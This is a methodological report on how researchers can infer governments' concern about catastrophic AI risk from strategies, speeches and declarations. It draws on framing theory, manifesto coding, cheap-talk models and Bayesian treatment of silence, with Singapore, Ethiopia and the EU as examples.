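# Inferring Governments' Concern About Catastrophic AI Risk from Official Documents

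## What is being measured, and why official words may not show it

Governments publish national strategies, company guidelines, ministers' speeches and joint declarations about artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, diplomats and campaigners read these texts partly to judge how worried a government is that AI could cause a catastrophe. They usually look for passages about catastrophe and treat the number or prominence of those passages as a measure of worry. Official documents in India, Singapore, Japan and South Korea often discuss responsible or trustworthy AI and seldom mention mass death or extinction, so by this measure their governments worry little. That may be correct, but the method works only if officials who fear a catastrophe say so in public documents, and they may have chosen not to.

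Singapore shows the difficulty. The government's *NAIS update*, published on 20 May 2026, revises its 2023 national AI strategy. About forty pages cover AI in factories, banks, ports and hospitals, as well as computing power, research and training. A chapter on trust covers testing tools, rules for particular sectors, scams, cyberattacks and misinformation. The update never mentions catastrophe, extinction or loss of control, meaning a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

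The document devotes none of its forty pages to catastrophe, which could reflect either indifference or tact. Its pages on international work may suggest tact. They record that Singapore twice gathered over 100 people for talks on AI safety research, in April 2025 and May 2026, the second time with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The minister who signed the foreword had also raised the missing subject two days before publication. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, told safety researchers that experts were bringing up "security concerns like loss of control". However, a country that wants to be an AI hub gains from hosting conferences, and the minister attributed the worry to experts without saying that she shared it. Damazo-Santos (2025), in *In Singapore, AI safety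 was never off the table*, came close to the tactful reading a year before the update, describing a city-state that kept safety on the agenda through collaboration behind the scenes.

The disagreement affects how people approach governments. They will bring evidence of the danger to a government they think does not believe in it, but will skip the evidence and discuss what to do if they think the government is privately worried. If they have misread the government, the meeting is wasted. People also generalise about Asian governments on thin evidence. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Asia Times (2025) wrote that "Asian countries" had taken neither side in the argument between innovation and regulation. Ajay's post *ai safety in japan has deeper problems than capital*, about building up safety work in Japan, reports that organisations in contact with Asian policymakers believe those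 policymakers think their governments have no leverage over computing power. The post adds that "Singapore knows it."

### The terms

In this report, catastrophic AI risk means the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting societal collapse, with extinction as the extreme case. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, instead classifies crises by how well states can respond to them. It defines a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and initially exceeds it, with large losses of life or "economic vitality". An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. A financial meltdown set off by AI trading is therefore a catastrophe under the CNAS definition, but it would count here only if it led to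 lasting societal collapse. So an official who warns of AI-driven bank runs could count as alarmed in one study and not in another, even if both studies interpret the warning the same way.

Concern means how likely and how serious a government's decision-makers think catastrophic AI risk is, whether or not they say so.

Responsible-AI language is the vocabulary of fairness, transparency, accountability, trust and inclusion, applied mainly to AI systems in use. For example, in describing the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, India's Press Information Bureau (2025) lists risks such as "bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion, and lack of transparency". It introduces the list with "Some of these include", which leaves room for other risks without naming any.

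### Frames

A text's framing is its choice of which problems, causes, judgements and remedies to put forward and which to leave out. These four parts come from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news. Journalists picked out certain civil wars abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels to be atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. The table applies the same four parts to AI, with invented examples.

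| Part of the frame | What the writer does | Example in responsible-AI language | Example in a catastrophic frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | Says what is going wrong and at what cost | A bank's AI system turns down sound borrowers from poor districts | An AI system acts against people's interests and nobody can stop it |
| Cause | Names what produces the problem | The training data under-represent those districts | Companies build systems faster than they learn to control them |
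| Judgement | Evaluates the cause and its effects | This is unfair to the borrowers | It is reckless to stake everyone's life on such systems |
| Remedy | Offers a treatment and predicts its effect | Regular audits and a right of appeal | States agree limits on training the most capable systems |

Entman points out that one sentence can contain several of these four parts, that many sentences contain none, and that a text need not contain all four. For example, the Government of Singapore writes that "autonomous AI systems operating in high-stakes domains need tailored safeguards". This proposes a remedy but barely states the problem, which a reader could take to be a medical error or something far worse. A document can also combine frames. In *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, Zhumadilov is measuring Entman's four parts in the national AI strategies of 86 countries. The preliminary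 result is that a strategy typically combines several frames, most commonly emphasizing building up national capacity. Catastrophic framing is therefore also a matter of degree, since it can make up a small share of a document's emphasis.

Entman locates frames in four places: the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture. A researcher who codes a strategy observes the text, but concern belongs to the communicator. An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, illustrates how far the text can diverge from the communicator's concern. Subjects chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 of them, while Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose A. A second experiment described the same programs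 in terms of deaths instead of lives saved, so that 400 people would die under the first program, and only 22 percent chose it. Entman is interested in the effect on readers, but the writers matter more here, because two officials with exactly the same forecast can write "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die."

### Four combinations of concern and framing

Since what officials believe and what they publish can vary separately, there are four cases to consider.

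| | Much catastrophic framing | Little catastrophic framing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High concern** | Ministers fear a catastrophe and say so. The strategy describes how it could happen and proposes a remedy. | Ministers fear a catastrophe and publish responsible-AI language. The fear comes up in closed briefings, if anywhere. |
| **Low concern** | Ministers doubt the danger, but their officials have taken strong wording from an ally, a summit text or an adviser's draft. | Ministers doubt the danger and the strategy deals with jobs, bias, fraud and growth. |

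A government that is worried about catastrophic AI risk but doesn't say so can publish exactly the same document as one that isn't worried. It might stay silent for diplomatic reasons, to avoid unsettling investors, or because the ministry writing the document has a narrow remit.

Strong wording is ambiguous too. CNAS notes that 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which affirmed AI's potential to cause "catastrophic" harm. A single negotiated text cannot show how worried each country was, because some delegations may have fought for the word while others merely accepted it. Leaders can also benefit from sounding alarmed. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, studied strategy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and argued that talk of looming dangers casts national leaders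 as saviours and makes unwelcome decisions easier to justify. Their examples of doomsday talk were vast job losses and an arms race, which are less severe than extinction. An analysis of rhetoric cannot establish that any leader was insincere, but it does show that leaders have a motive to voice fear whether or not they feel it.

These errors will not cancel out in a large sample either. If governments in one region habitually leave their worries out of official documents, and governments in another habitually endorse strongly worded statements, a comparison of their documents will show a difference in concern even if there is none.

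### Whose belief counts

A prime minister, an economics ministry, a defence ministry, a safety institute (a public body that tests advanced AI systems) and a panel of outside advisers may all think different things about AI risk, but a sentence like "Japan is not worried about AI catastrophe" describes a government as if it had one mind. Bareis and Katzenbach cite research which found that a state usually contains several competing visions of the future. They also found that the label "AI strategy" covered different kinds of document, from the summary of a White House meeting with industry to a French expert report. The people who wrote a document may not be the people who hold the beliefs it expresses.

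A group's view does not follow from its members' views in any simple way, so counting the officials who are concerned may not show whether their government is. For example, a committee might have three ministers. The first expects very capable AI within ten years and expects people to lose control of it. The second expects the AI but thinks people will stay in control. The third thinks people would lose control of such a system but does not expect anyone to build it. Two of the three expect the AI, and two think people would lose control of it, so a strategy that the committee drafts premise by premise will seem to express alarm, even though only one minister expects the loss of control. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

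Another option is to define a government's belief as its official position. A government could then have no concern that its official position left out, so there would be nothing to investigate.

In this report, a government's concern means the concern of the people with the authority to decide: the head of government, and the ministers and senior officials whose assessment would determine what the state did. For Singapore, an obvious place to look is the National AI Council, which Prime Minister Lawrence Wong chairs (Government of Singapore). The fears of a researcher at a safety institute are evidence of what decision-makers may have heard, but they become the government's concern only if decision-makers come to share them. Where decision-makers disagree, the disagreement itself should be reported, because averaging their views would misstate the government's position. The description also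 needs a date, since that position can change with the government. Bareis and Katzenbach observe that the American position on AI changed substantially when a new administration took over after the 2016 election.

### Two things that resemble low concern

Low concern means that the people in charge have thought about catastrophic AI risk and consider it improbable or not very serious. Ministers who have never thought about it have made no such judgement, but their documents will also omit it. A government that signed the Bletchley Declaration is unlikely to be completely ignorant of the risk, but someone can read a phrase in a summit text without ever asking whether it is true.

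Low priority can also be mistaken for a lack of concern, and this is probably the more common case. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) opens with a remark by Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". He could say this whether he thought AI was harmless or only less pressing than his country's inaction. The study covers 35 speeches, press releases and statements from African governments and the African Union, along with national strategies and frameworks. Every government presented AI as a means of development. Where safety came up, the discussion was mostly about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. The study found little about longer-term dangers, among which it includes advanced systems with goals that conflict with human welfare.

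Iluobe and Selvan consider the explanation that poor countries treat AI safety as a luxury, to be addressed once people have electricity and health care. They find it incomplete because some of the harms have already arrived and because technology companies influence what governments treat as urgent. These are fair objections to ranking AI safety below other needs, but they are not evidence of how likely any African leader thinks a catastrophe is. Iluobe and Selvan are careful to say that they studied how governments present AI in public, but when they ask why those governments "overlook" AI safety, they begin to make claims about what governments think.

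Priority also depends on what a government thinks it can change. A minister might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in twenty and spend nothing on it because she believes her country can't change the odds. The belief about computing power that Ajay attributes to Asian governments could lead to the same inaction. Despite the minister's worry, her ministry's strategy might well be about something else, such as hospitals. A workable plan could persuade her to act, whereas a minister who has considered the danger and dismissed it would need new evidence, and one who has never considered it might need only a good briefing.

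### Reliability and validity

Content analysis is the systematic coding of texts into categories so that researchers can count and compare them. The coding's reliability is the degree to which different coders, or the same coder at different times, give the same text the same code, and its validity is the degree to which it measures what its users say it measures.

A speech from the launch of Singapore's 2023 strategy would test the reliability of most coding schemes. In *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*, Wong (2023), then deputy prime minister, said that AI models may work well 99 percent of the time but that the remaining 1 percent could "wreak havoc and lead to disastrous consequences". He also foresaw machines with human-level cognitive abilities, promised guard rails against "systemic risks", and warned that one failed model could have knock-on effects around the world.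 One coder will classify this as catastrophic risk, while another will classify it as ordinary malfunction because the "disastrous consequences" follow a list of deepfakes and scams and concern faulty decisions. Careful coders can therefore produce different counts, and those counts partly reflect the coder's judgment. Zhumadilov describes the reliability of frame measurement as a long-standing concern.

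Validity is harder to secure, because people can agree perfectly on a result that doesn't measure what they want it to. Anyone who searches the 2026 update for "catastrophe" will find zero occurrences. That count is an accurate measure of how often the word occurs and a reasonable measure of catastrophic framing, though it would miss a passage that described the danger in other words. It may be a very poor measure of concern.

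The ratings in Iluobe and Selvan have the same problem, though they rely on human judgement instead of a search. Nigeria's strategy is rated "High" on safety, partly because it includes a formal risk assessment scheme. That is a sensible score for attention to governance, but it is almost no evidence of concern about catastrophe. Ethiopia gets "Med-High" for its strategy and "Low" for its speeches and press releases. Both scores may describe the texts correctly, but a reader still couldn't tell which better reflects how worried Ethiopia's leaders are. More careful coding would not help much, because any gap between the leaders' opinions and the texts arises before coding begins.

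## How a worry can be left out of a published document

Researchers who study party manifestos have to infer parties' positions from what the parties publish. *Treating words as data with error* (Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov, 2009) describes the stages between a party's position and the researchers' data. The party has a true position and decides what message to send, which may differ from that position. Its staff then write a text, and a coder turns the text into data. The same stages apply when a ministry writes about AI, and a worry can drop out between any two of them.

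### From position to data

Ministers who fear a catastrophe may decide not to tell a particular audience about it in a particular document. If they have a standing reason for this, the omission is systematic, and they will leave the worry out whenever that reason applies. For example, if a finance ministry believes that talk of extinction scares off investors, its next ten publications will omit extinction too, and a researcher who reads all ten will be no closer to knowing what the ministers think about it.

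Chance plays a larger part when officials turn the message into sentences. Two drafters with identical instructions will write different texts, and one may give a minor theme a paragraph while the other leaves it out. Suppose a ministry means to give catastrophe about one sentence in 500, and each sentence is an independent draw. A guideline of 250 sentences would then omit the subject 61 percent of the time (0.998 to the power of 250). A strategy of 1,000 sentences would omit it 14 percent of the time, and one of 2,000 sentences only 2 percent. Ministries plan whole chapters rather than single sentences, so long documents probably omit the subject by accident more often than these figures suggest. Still, longer documents are less likely to omit it. Benoit (2009) similarly argues in *Issues and Challenges in Estimating Political Preferences from Text* that longer manifestos allow more certain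 estimates.

Benoit and his co-authors measured this chance variation by resampling. They built a new manifesto by drawing statements at random from a coded one, putting each back before the next draw, and repeated this many times. The British Conservatives' 1997 manifesto scores 25.7 on the left-right scale they used, and the resampling gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 20.7 to 31.4.

The method resamples only the sentences in the published document. Singapore's 2026 AI update never mentions catastrophe, so every resample of it would contain zero mentions, and the confidence interval would run from zero to zero. Benoit and colleagues set out to estimate only nonsystematic, or random, error, such as the accidents of drafting. A minister's decision to keep quiet is not random, so even an interval of zero width doesn't rule it out.

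Coding adds both random and systematic errors. A tired coder makes random mistakes, while a codebook that puts "loss of control" under cybersecurity leads every coder to make the same mistake. In *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) report an experiment in which trained coders worked on sample manifestos, and they call the misclassification "serious and systemic". Readers often agree about simpler texts. In Sharma and Bhatt (2026), *Clear Messages, Ambiguous Audiences*, a study of 5,000 social media messages by American politicians, coders' average confidence was above 0.99. It fell by 1.79 percentage points when they had to identify the audience of messages in the constituency category, so even the small disagreements had a pattern. However, even an almost perfectly clear message can leave out what its author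 fears most.

A minister's own speech may be a better guide to a government's concern than its AI strategy, although officials often draft those speeches as well. Benoit (2020), in *Text as Data*, argues that what politicians say is better evidence of their inner states than what they do. He cites research that found legislators' speeches more sincere than their votes, because party discipline governs the votes. An AI strategy is more like a vote than a speech, because several ministries clear it and an official who disagrees with a paragraph can't publish a dissent.

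### Six filters and their traces

Anyone who claims that a government is hiding its worry should be able to name the pressure that keeps it quiet and say what else that pressure would have changed, because otherwise any document would fit the claim. Six such pressures seem plausible for AI. The evidence for two of them, the ministry's mandate and the conventions of official documents, is fairly direct, while the case for the other four rests mainly on incentives.

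Officials may leave a worry out of a published document to avoid frightening the public, or to avoid being asked why the government lets companies build something it thinks could kill everyone. French election candidates show a mild form of this caution. Le Pennec (2024), in *Strategic Campaign Communication*, analysed 30,000 manifestos from two-round elections and found that candidates advertised neutral, non-policy topics when they needed to reach a broader electorate. If fear of alarm explains a government's silence on AI, the same government should also avoid other frightening subjects. A government that publishes death estimates for earthquakes and pandemics evidently trusts its public with bad news, so this explanation would need a reason why AI is different. The silence should also ease once newspapers cover the danger widely, since an official statement would then add little fear.

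A government may leave a worry about AI catastrophe out of a document to avoid putting off investors in data centres and chip factories, who may take a warning about extinction as a sign that strict rules are coming. If so, the worry should be missing most often from documents that investors read, such as investment brochures and English-language strategies, and less often from answers to parliament. The government should also keep quiet about other things that put investors off, such as electricity shortages. Some trade partners, however, reward warnings. If a government stays silent even when it addresses a partner that talks openly about catastrophe, a wish to protect business is a poor explanation.

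Domestic AI companies can directly ask a ministry to delete a passage, often by commenting on a draft in a public consultation. If companies object to a draft's passage on loss of control and the final version omits it, that is good evidence that their objections led to the deletion. The draft also shows that somebody in the ministry thought the subject worth including. This explanation is much less plausible in countries where no local company builds the most advanced systems, because industry there has less reason to object to warnings about them and might even welcome rules that fall on foreign rivals.

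A document can omit catastrophic risk because the subject falls outside the drafting ministry's mandate, without anyone hiding a worry. An economics ministry, for example, writes about productivity because that is its job. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press to see how each presented AI as a security matter. They compared a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

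| Share of all codings in the document | National Security Commission, 2019 | Executive order, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that the two bodies' missions explain the contrast, and consider the administration's politics as a further explanation. The missions may explain it, but the documents were also written four years apart, under different presidents. A State Department statement from 2024 is easier to compare with the executive order because both came from the same administration. The order dealt at length with risk, including dangers from biotechnology and cyberattacks. The statement mentioned neither immediate threats nor future risks, but that omission gives little reason to think the government had stopped worrying about them.

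If an economics ministry leaves catastrophic AI risk out of a document because its mandate is narrow, it should also leave out other subjects outside that mandate, such as military AI, and bodies with wider mandates should cover what it omits. If the defence ministry and the national security council also leave the risk out of the documents they release, the economics ministry's mandate explains little of the omission.

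A worry can also be left out because it doesn't suit the type of document. A national strategy is usually a plan for growth, whereas a national risk register lists things that could go wrong, so an official who put extinction in the strategy would be breaking with custom. Custom also affects vocabulary. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that administrative bodies use their existing rules and procedures to turn exceptional threats into matters of routine regulation. They also found that "catastrophic" recurred in statements by an international group of AI scientists with an urgency they did not see in domestic government documents.

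A worry left out of a published document may still appear there as a remedy with no stated problem. The 2023 executive order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and evaluation results. That requirement would be odd if officials cared only about biased lending, since a small model can discriminate as well as a large one. Such remedies are worth looking for in documents that never mention catastrophe, but they are ambiguous evidence, because a government might want the same reports to catch cyberattacks or monitor a strategic industry. Comparison with another technology helps to identify omissions that are customary in a type of document. If a government's biotechnology strategy omits engineered pandemics while its health-security plans discuss them, its AI strategy may omit catastrophe because of the same custom.

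In a joint declaration, every delegation must also accept the wording. Suppose that 28 delegations negotiate a text and that each has only a 5 percent chance of refusing the word "extinction". If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95 to the power of 28, or about 24 percent. The word will usually be dropped even though almost every delegation would have accepted it. The countries that wanted it are then likely to use it in their national statements at the same meeting, or in declarations with a smaller group of allies. If a government's own statements are just as mild as the joint text, the other delegations' objections don't explain that mildness.

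Most of these traces would show only that a government is under pressure to leave worries out. A ministry may censor itself for the sake of investors even if it has no worry to hide. A deleted passage or a franker private statement is more useful because it contains the worry itself. People who suspect concealment ought to become less confident if they look where the worry should have surfaced and find nothing, rather than conclude that the government hides it unusually well.

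Heavily filtered public texts can still be useful. Benoit describes a 1951 study in which Leites and colleagues compared the articles that Soviet Politburo members published for Stalin's seventieth birthday. The members knew that other insiders would read the articles as signals in the struggle to succeed Stalin, and the study found measurable differences between groups of articles. When everyone expects careful wording, an informed reader can learn a good deal from a small departure from it.

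### Cheap talk with two audiences

A published document reaches investors, voters and foreign officials at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) presents an economic model of how this affects honesty. In the model, a speaker knows a fact that two listeners don't. Each listener chooses between two actions and wants the one that suits the fact, while the speaker cares about what both of them do. The speaker's statements are cheap talk, which means that the speaker gives up nothing by making them and isn't bound by them, and the listeners can't verify them.

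Cheap talk informs a listener only if the speaker has no reason to lie, whichever way the fact turns out. Suppose that the fact is either A or B. Let v(A) be what the speaker gains when A is true and the first listener believes A instead of B, and let v(B) be the gain when B is true and that listener believes B instead of A. Let w(A) and w(B) be the same gains for the second listener. The conditions for an honest exchange are then:

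- In private with the first listener, v(A) and v(B) must both be at least zero.
- In private with the second listener, w(A) and w(B) must both be at least zero.
- In public, v(A) + w(A) and v(B) + w(B) must both be at least zero, because the speaker has to tell both listeners the same thing.

Even when these conditions hold, another outcome is possible in which the speaker's words carry no information and the listeners sensibly ignore them.

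Now suppose the speaker is a government, and the fact is whether it is concerned about catastrophic AI risk. The first listener is a group of foreign safety partners, who respond to a worried government with invitations and joint research. The second is a group of investors. Suppose a concerned government that names extinction risk in a public text gains 1 from the partners and loses 3 from the investors. If it names the risk in a closed meeting with the partners, it gains 1 and loses nothing. If it stays silent, it scores 0.

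An unconcerned government also loses 3 from investors. It gains 1 from the partners, as a concerned government does, if it enjoys the access they offer, but loses 1 if it regards joint safety work as a waste of its staff's time.

| Government | From partners | From investors | Total in a public text | Total in a closed meeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned | +1 | −3 | −2 | +1 |
| Unconcerned and keen on access | +1 | −3 | −2 | +1 |
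| Unconcerned and burdened by joint work | −1 | −3 | −4 | −1 |

All three governments do better by leaving extinction out of the public text, so they publish the same text, and a reader who has only that text cannot tell them apart. Real governments vary more than this, and some worried ones would mention extinction anyway. How much silence should lower an estimate of concern therefore depends on how often each kind of government stays silent.

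The closed meeting is more informative only if the partners know that an unconcerned government would find joint work a burden. They can then believe a government that professes worry, because an unconcerned one would lose by pretending. Farrell and Gibbons call this case subversion, because the investors' presence prevents an honest exchange that the government could have had with the partners alone. Their examples include summit meetings, where playing to the public could leave "only vacuous posturing". But if an unconcerned government wants the access, it will profess worry behind closed doors too. A private confession is then no more informative than public silence, so people who meet officials in private should ask what those officials stand to gain from agreeing with them.

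If the investors' reaction reduced the government's payoff by only 0.5 instead of 3, a concerned government would gain 0.5 by naming the risk in public, while a burdened unconcerned one would lose 1.5. Readers could then tell those two apart from the public text. An audience can therefore make a speaker more honest as well as less, and Farrell and Gibbons show that whenever a speaker would be honest with each listener in private, honesty in public is also possible. In the closed meeting, if there is a chance p that the investors hear what was said, the concerned government expects to lose 3p against a gain of 1, so it will speak only if p is below one third.

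A government can also benefit from being vague. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each candidate will stay at the firm as long as she thinks she has a fair chance, and the loser will leave once she knows she has lost. The boss keeps both by saying nothing. A government is in a similar position if safety partners assume that it shares their worry and investors assume that it doesn't, because any clear statement would disappoint one side. Singapore, which hosts safety researchers and also wants to be an AI hub, could be in this position, but vagueness would suit its ministers whether they were worried or not.

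Laboratory evidence supports the broad idea. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play such games and found that adding a second audience changed the communication between the speaker and the first. Speakers also conveyed more information in games where theory allowed an honest outcome. The theory is more complicated when there are more than two possible facts, as there are here, because a government can be unworried, slightly worried or very worried. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) gave the speaker three possible types and found cases where the speaker conveys information to the listeners in private even though no public statement is credible. Farrell and Gibbons's simpler model rules out such cases.

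The model leaves out reputation, which might make a government tell the truth now so that others believe it later. It also treats the investors' reaction as given. Some investors may prefer a country that takes dangers seriously, in which case the 3 in the example would be smaller or change sign. Anyone who applies the argument to a particular country needs some evidence of what its officials think investors want to hear.

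### Borrowed alarm

With different payoffs, the same reasoning can lead an unconcerned government to issue strong warnings. If the partners offer 3 and the investors take away only 1, an unconcerned government that wants access gains 2 by naming extinction risk. The reward might be a seat at a summit, a reputation as a serious AI power, or early access to companies' unreleased models for testing. Sometimes a drafter short of time copies a paragraph from an ally's strategy without weighing the payoffs. Copying also distorts the data, since a coder who finds the same sentence in ten strategies will record ten warnings.

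AI companies may also cause a worry to be left out. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares them with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives draw attention to a hypothetical end of civilisation, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and presents the companies as the only ones able to control their inventions. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it.

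Kayser-Bril's main political example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. In September, von der Leyen used its words in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), whose review finds much of the academic literature on existential risk from AI speculative, write that she "literally echoed" the warning. According to Kayser-Bril, she praised voluntary rules designed by AI companies in the United States within seconds of giving the warning, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

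This is good evidence that von der Leyen borrowed the words, but much weaker evidence that she didn't mean them. A politician who feared extinction could welcome voluntary rules as the quickest restraint available. Weakening the AI Act seems harder to reconcile with that fear, but Kayser-Bril says politicians were then discussing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Someone who thought those problems minor compared with extinction might have given up rules about them and still sincerely feared extinction.

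Kayser-Bril also notes that American government texts from 2016 and European Commission texts from 2021 never list societal collapse among the risks of AI, and he infers that policymakers then had only proven harms in mind. But any of the six filters could have caused that omission. His chronology also has at least one exception. In its national AI strategy of 2021, before the open letters of 2023, the British government said it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously.

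Another problem with treating borrowed words as empty is that the speaker may believe them. If the companies' campaign succeeded by persuading politicians, the politicians became concerned, whatever the companies' motives were. Kayser-Bril himself thinks politicians probably found the message more relatable than one about statistical biases. People take most of their beliefs about technical dangers from specialists, often along with the specialists' phrasing. A health minister who repeats an epidemiologist's sentence about a new virus may be very frightened of it. Von der Leyen may also have kept the exact wording to show that the claim came from experts and that she had not exaggerated it. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the well-known scientists who share the worry give it considerable legitimacy.

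What a government does afterwards can help show whether it believed the warning or only copied the phrase. Officials who believe the warning should eventually explain in their own words how the catastrophe might happen, and repeat the warning to audiences that won't reward them for it. Officials who only copied the phrase are more likely to drop it when the summit ends. In October 2024 the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent advocate of the extinction warning, to chair one of the working groups on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. This is some evidence that the Commission took the warning seriously and didn't just want a striking line for a speech, although his scientific standing alone could explain the choice.

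## How much silence or mention should change an estimate

A document that leaves out catastrophe is evidence of low concern only if worried governments are less likely than unworried ones to leave it out. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how far the estimate should move. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

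The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the government is concerned, divided by its probability if the government is not. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate of concern, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. The examples below treat concern as yes-or-no, although it has degrees. All their percentages for governments are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

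Suppose a reader starts with a 50 percent estimate that a government is concerned, then finds no mention of catastrophe in its AI strategy. If concerned governments omit the subject from such strategies 70 percent of the time and unconcerned ones 95 percent, the likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74. The odds fall from 1 to 1 to 0.74 to 1, a probability of about 42 percent. A reader who started at 80 percent would end at about 75, and one who started at 20 would end at about 16.

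The same assumptions imply that 30 percent of concerned governments and 5 percent of unconcerned ones volunteer a mention. A mention is therefore six times as likely from a concerned government, and would have raised the estimate from 50 to about 86 percent. It moves the estimate much further than silence does because it is rarer. Before opening the strategy, the reader should put the probability of silence at 82.5 percent.

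| Observation | Probability if concerned | Probability if unconcerned | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 50% | Weight in decibels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence in a published strategy | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% | −1.3 |
| Silence in a closed meeting | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 17% | −6.8 |
| Volunteered mention in a published strategy | 30% | 5% | 6.0 | 86% | +7.8 |
| Signature on a joint declaration that mentions catastrophe | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 53% | +0.5 |

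Silence in the closed meeting should change the estimate more, but only because a concerned government would probably have spoken there. The signature should barely change it, since most unconcerned governments would have signed too.

The decibel column follows Fairfield and Charman's *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), a guide to using Bayes' rule on qualitative evidence such as interviews and archives. A weight in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a reader can add weights instead of multiplying ratios. Fairfield and Charman suggest about 30 decibels for decisive evidence and cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that people can't reliably judge differences in belief smaller than about one decibel. By Good's standard, the evidence from the signature is too weak to notice, and the evidence from the silent strategy is barely noticeable.

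They also recommend naming the source when describing the evidence, as in "source S stated X" rather than just X. The equivalent for silence would be "the economics ministry's English-language strategy omits catastrophe", since the probabilities depend on who wrote the document and for whom.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Bertrand Russell asked whether we should believe in a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small to detect from Earth, because nobody can disprove it. Nobody would have seen the teapot whether or not it existed, so the lack of sightings has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, contrast this with someone who says nothing when a partner accuses them of an affair. An innocent person would probably have denied it, so the silence is some evidence of an affair. Oaksford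 and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the standard examples of arguments from missing evidence, which logic textbooks often call fallacies, are merely weak. On the numbers above, one AI strategy that doesn't mention catastrophic risk is also only weak evidence that a government is unconcerned.

Young and colleagues model silence as the result of a conflict between what speakers want others to believe and their need to be accurate. They tested the model on 325 British participants, who read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about tax reforms. Participants took silence about whether the reforms had made the nation wealthier as a sign that they hadn't, and silence about whether the reforms had worsened the nation's debt as a sign that they had. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister rather than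 a junior member, and when the question was asked in parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than in the street.

The experiment measured how listeners interpret silence, which may differ from politicians' actual reasons for it. The model also did less well in another experiment, about misconduct at work, and Young and colleagues suspect this was because participants allowed for loyalty between colleagues. Officials are loyal to colleagues too, and a civil servant who says nothing about catastrophe may only be avoiding taking a position before the minister does.

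On this model, silence can raise an estimate of concern. Suppose an opposition member asks a minister in parliament whether AI could kill a large part of the population. An unconcerned minister who wants to reassure the public can easily say no. If unconcerned ministers say no 60 percent of the time and dodge the question 40 percent of the time, while concerned ministers dodge it 60 percent of the time, a dodge has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises an estimate of 50 percent to 60 percent. A strategy that omits catastrophe is different because it isn't a reply to a direct question. A dodge is also weak evidence if the minister has an overriding reason not to answer, such as a court case in progress.

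In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer rejects the view that absence counts as evidence only when researchers strongly expected to find something. Geologists who study the distant past rarely have such expectations, but they still use missing evidence. Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a starting point for investigating related hypotheses. Bayes' rule doesn't require a strong expectation either. In the example, a concerned government had only a 30 percent chance of mentioning catastrophe, and silence still counted slightly against concern. But Brewer's point suggests that finding out why the ministry left the subject out of its strategy would be more useful than lowering an estimate by eight points.

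### Ten silent documents

Many weak documents add up to strong evidence only if their omissions are largely independent. If ten documents from one government all omit catastrophe, and the omissions are fully independent, the likelihood ratio is (0.70 / 0.95)^10, or about 0.047. The estimated probability that the government is concerned then falls from 50 to about 4.5 percent.

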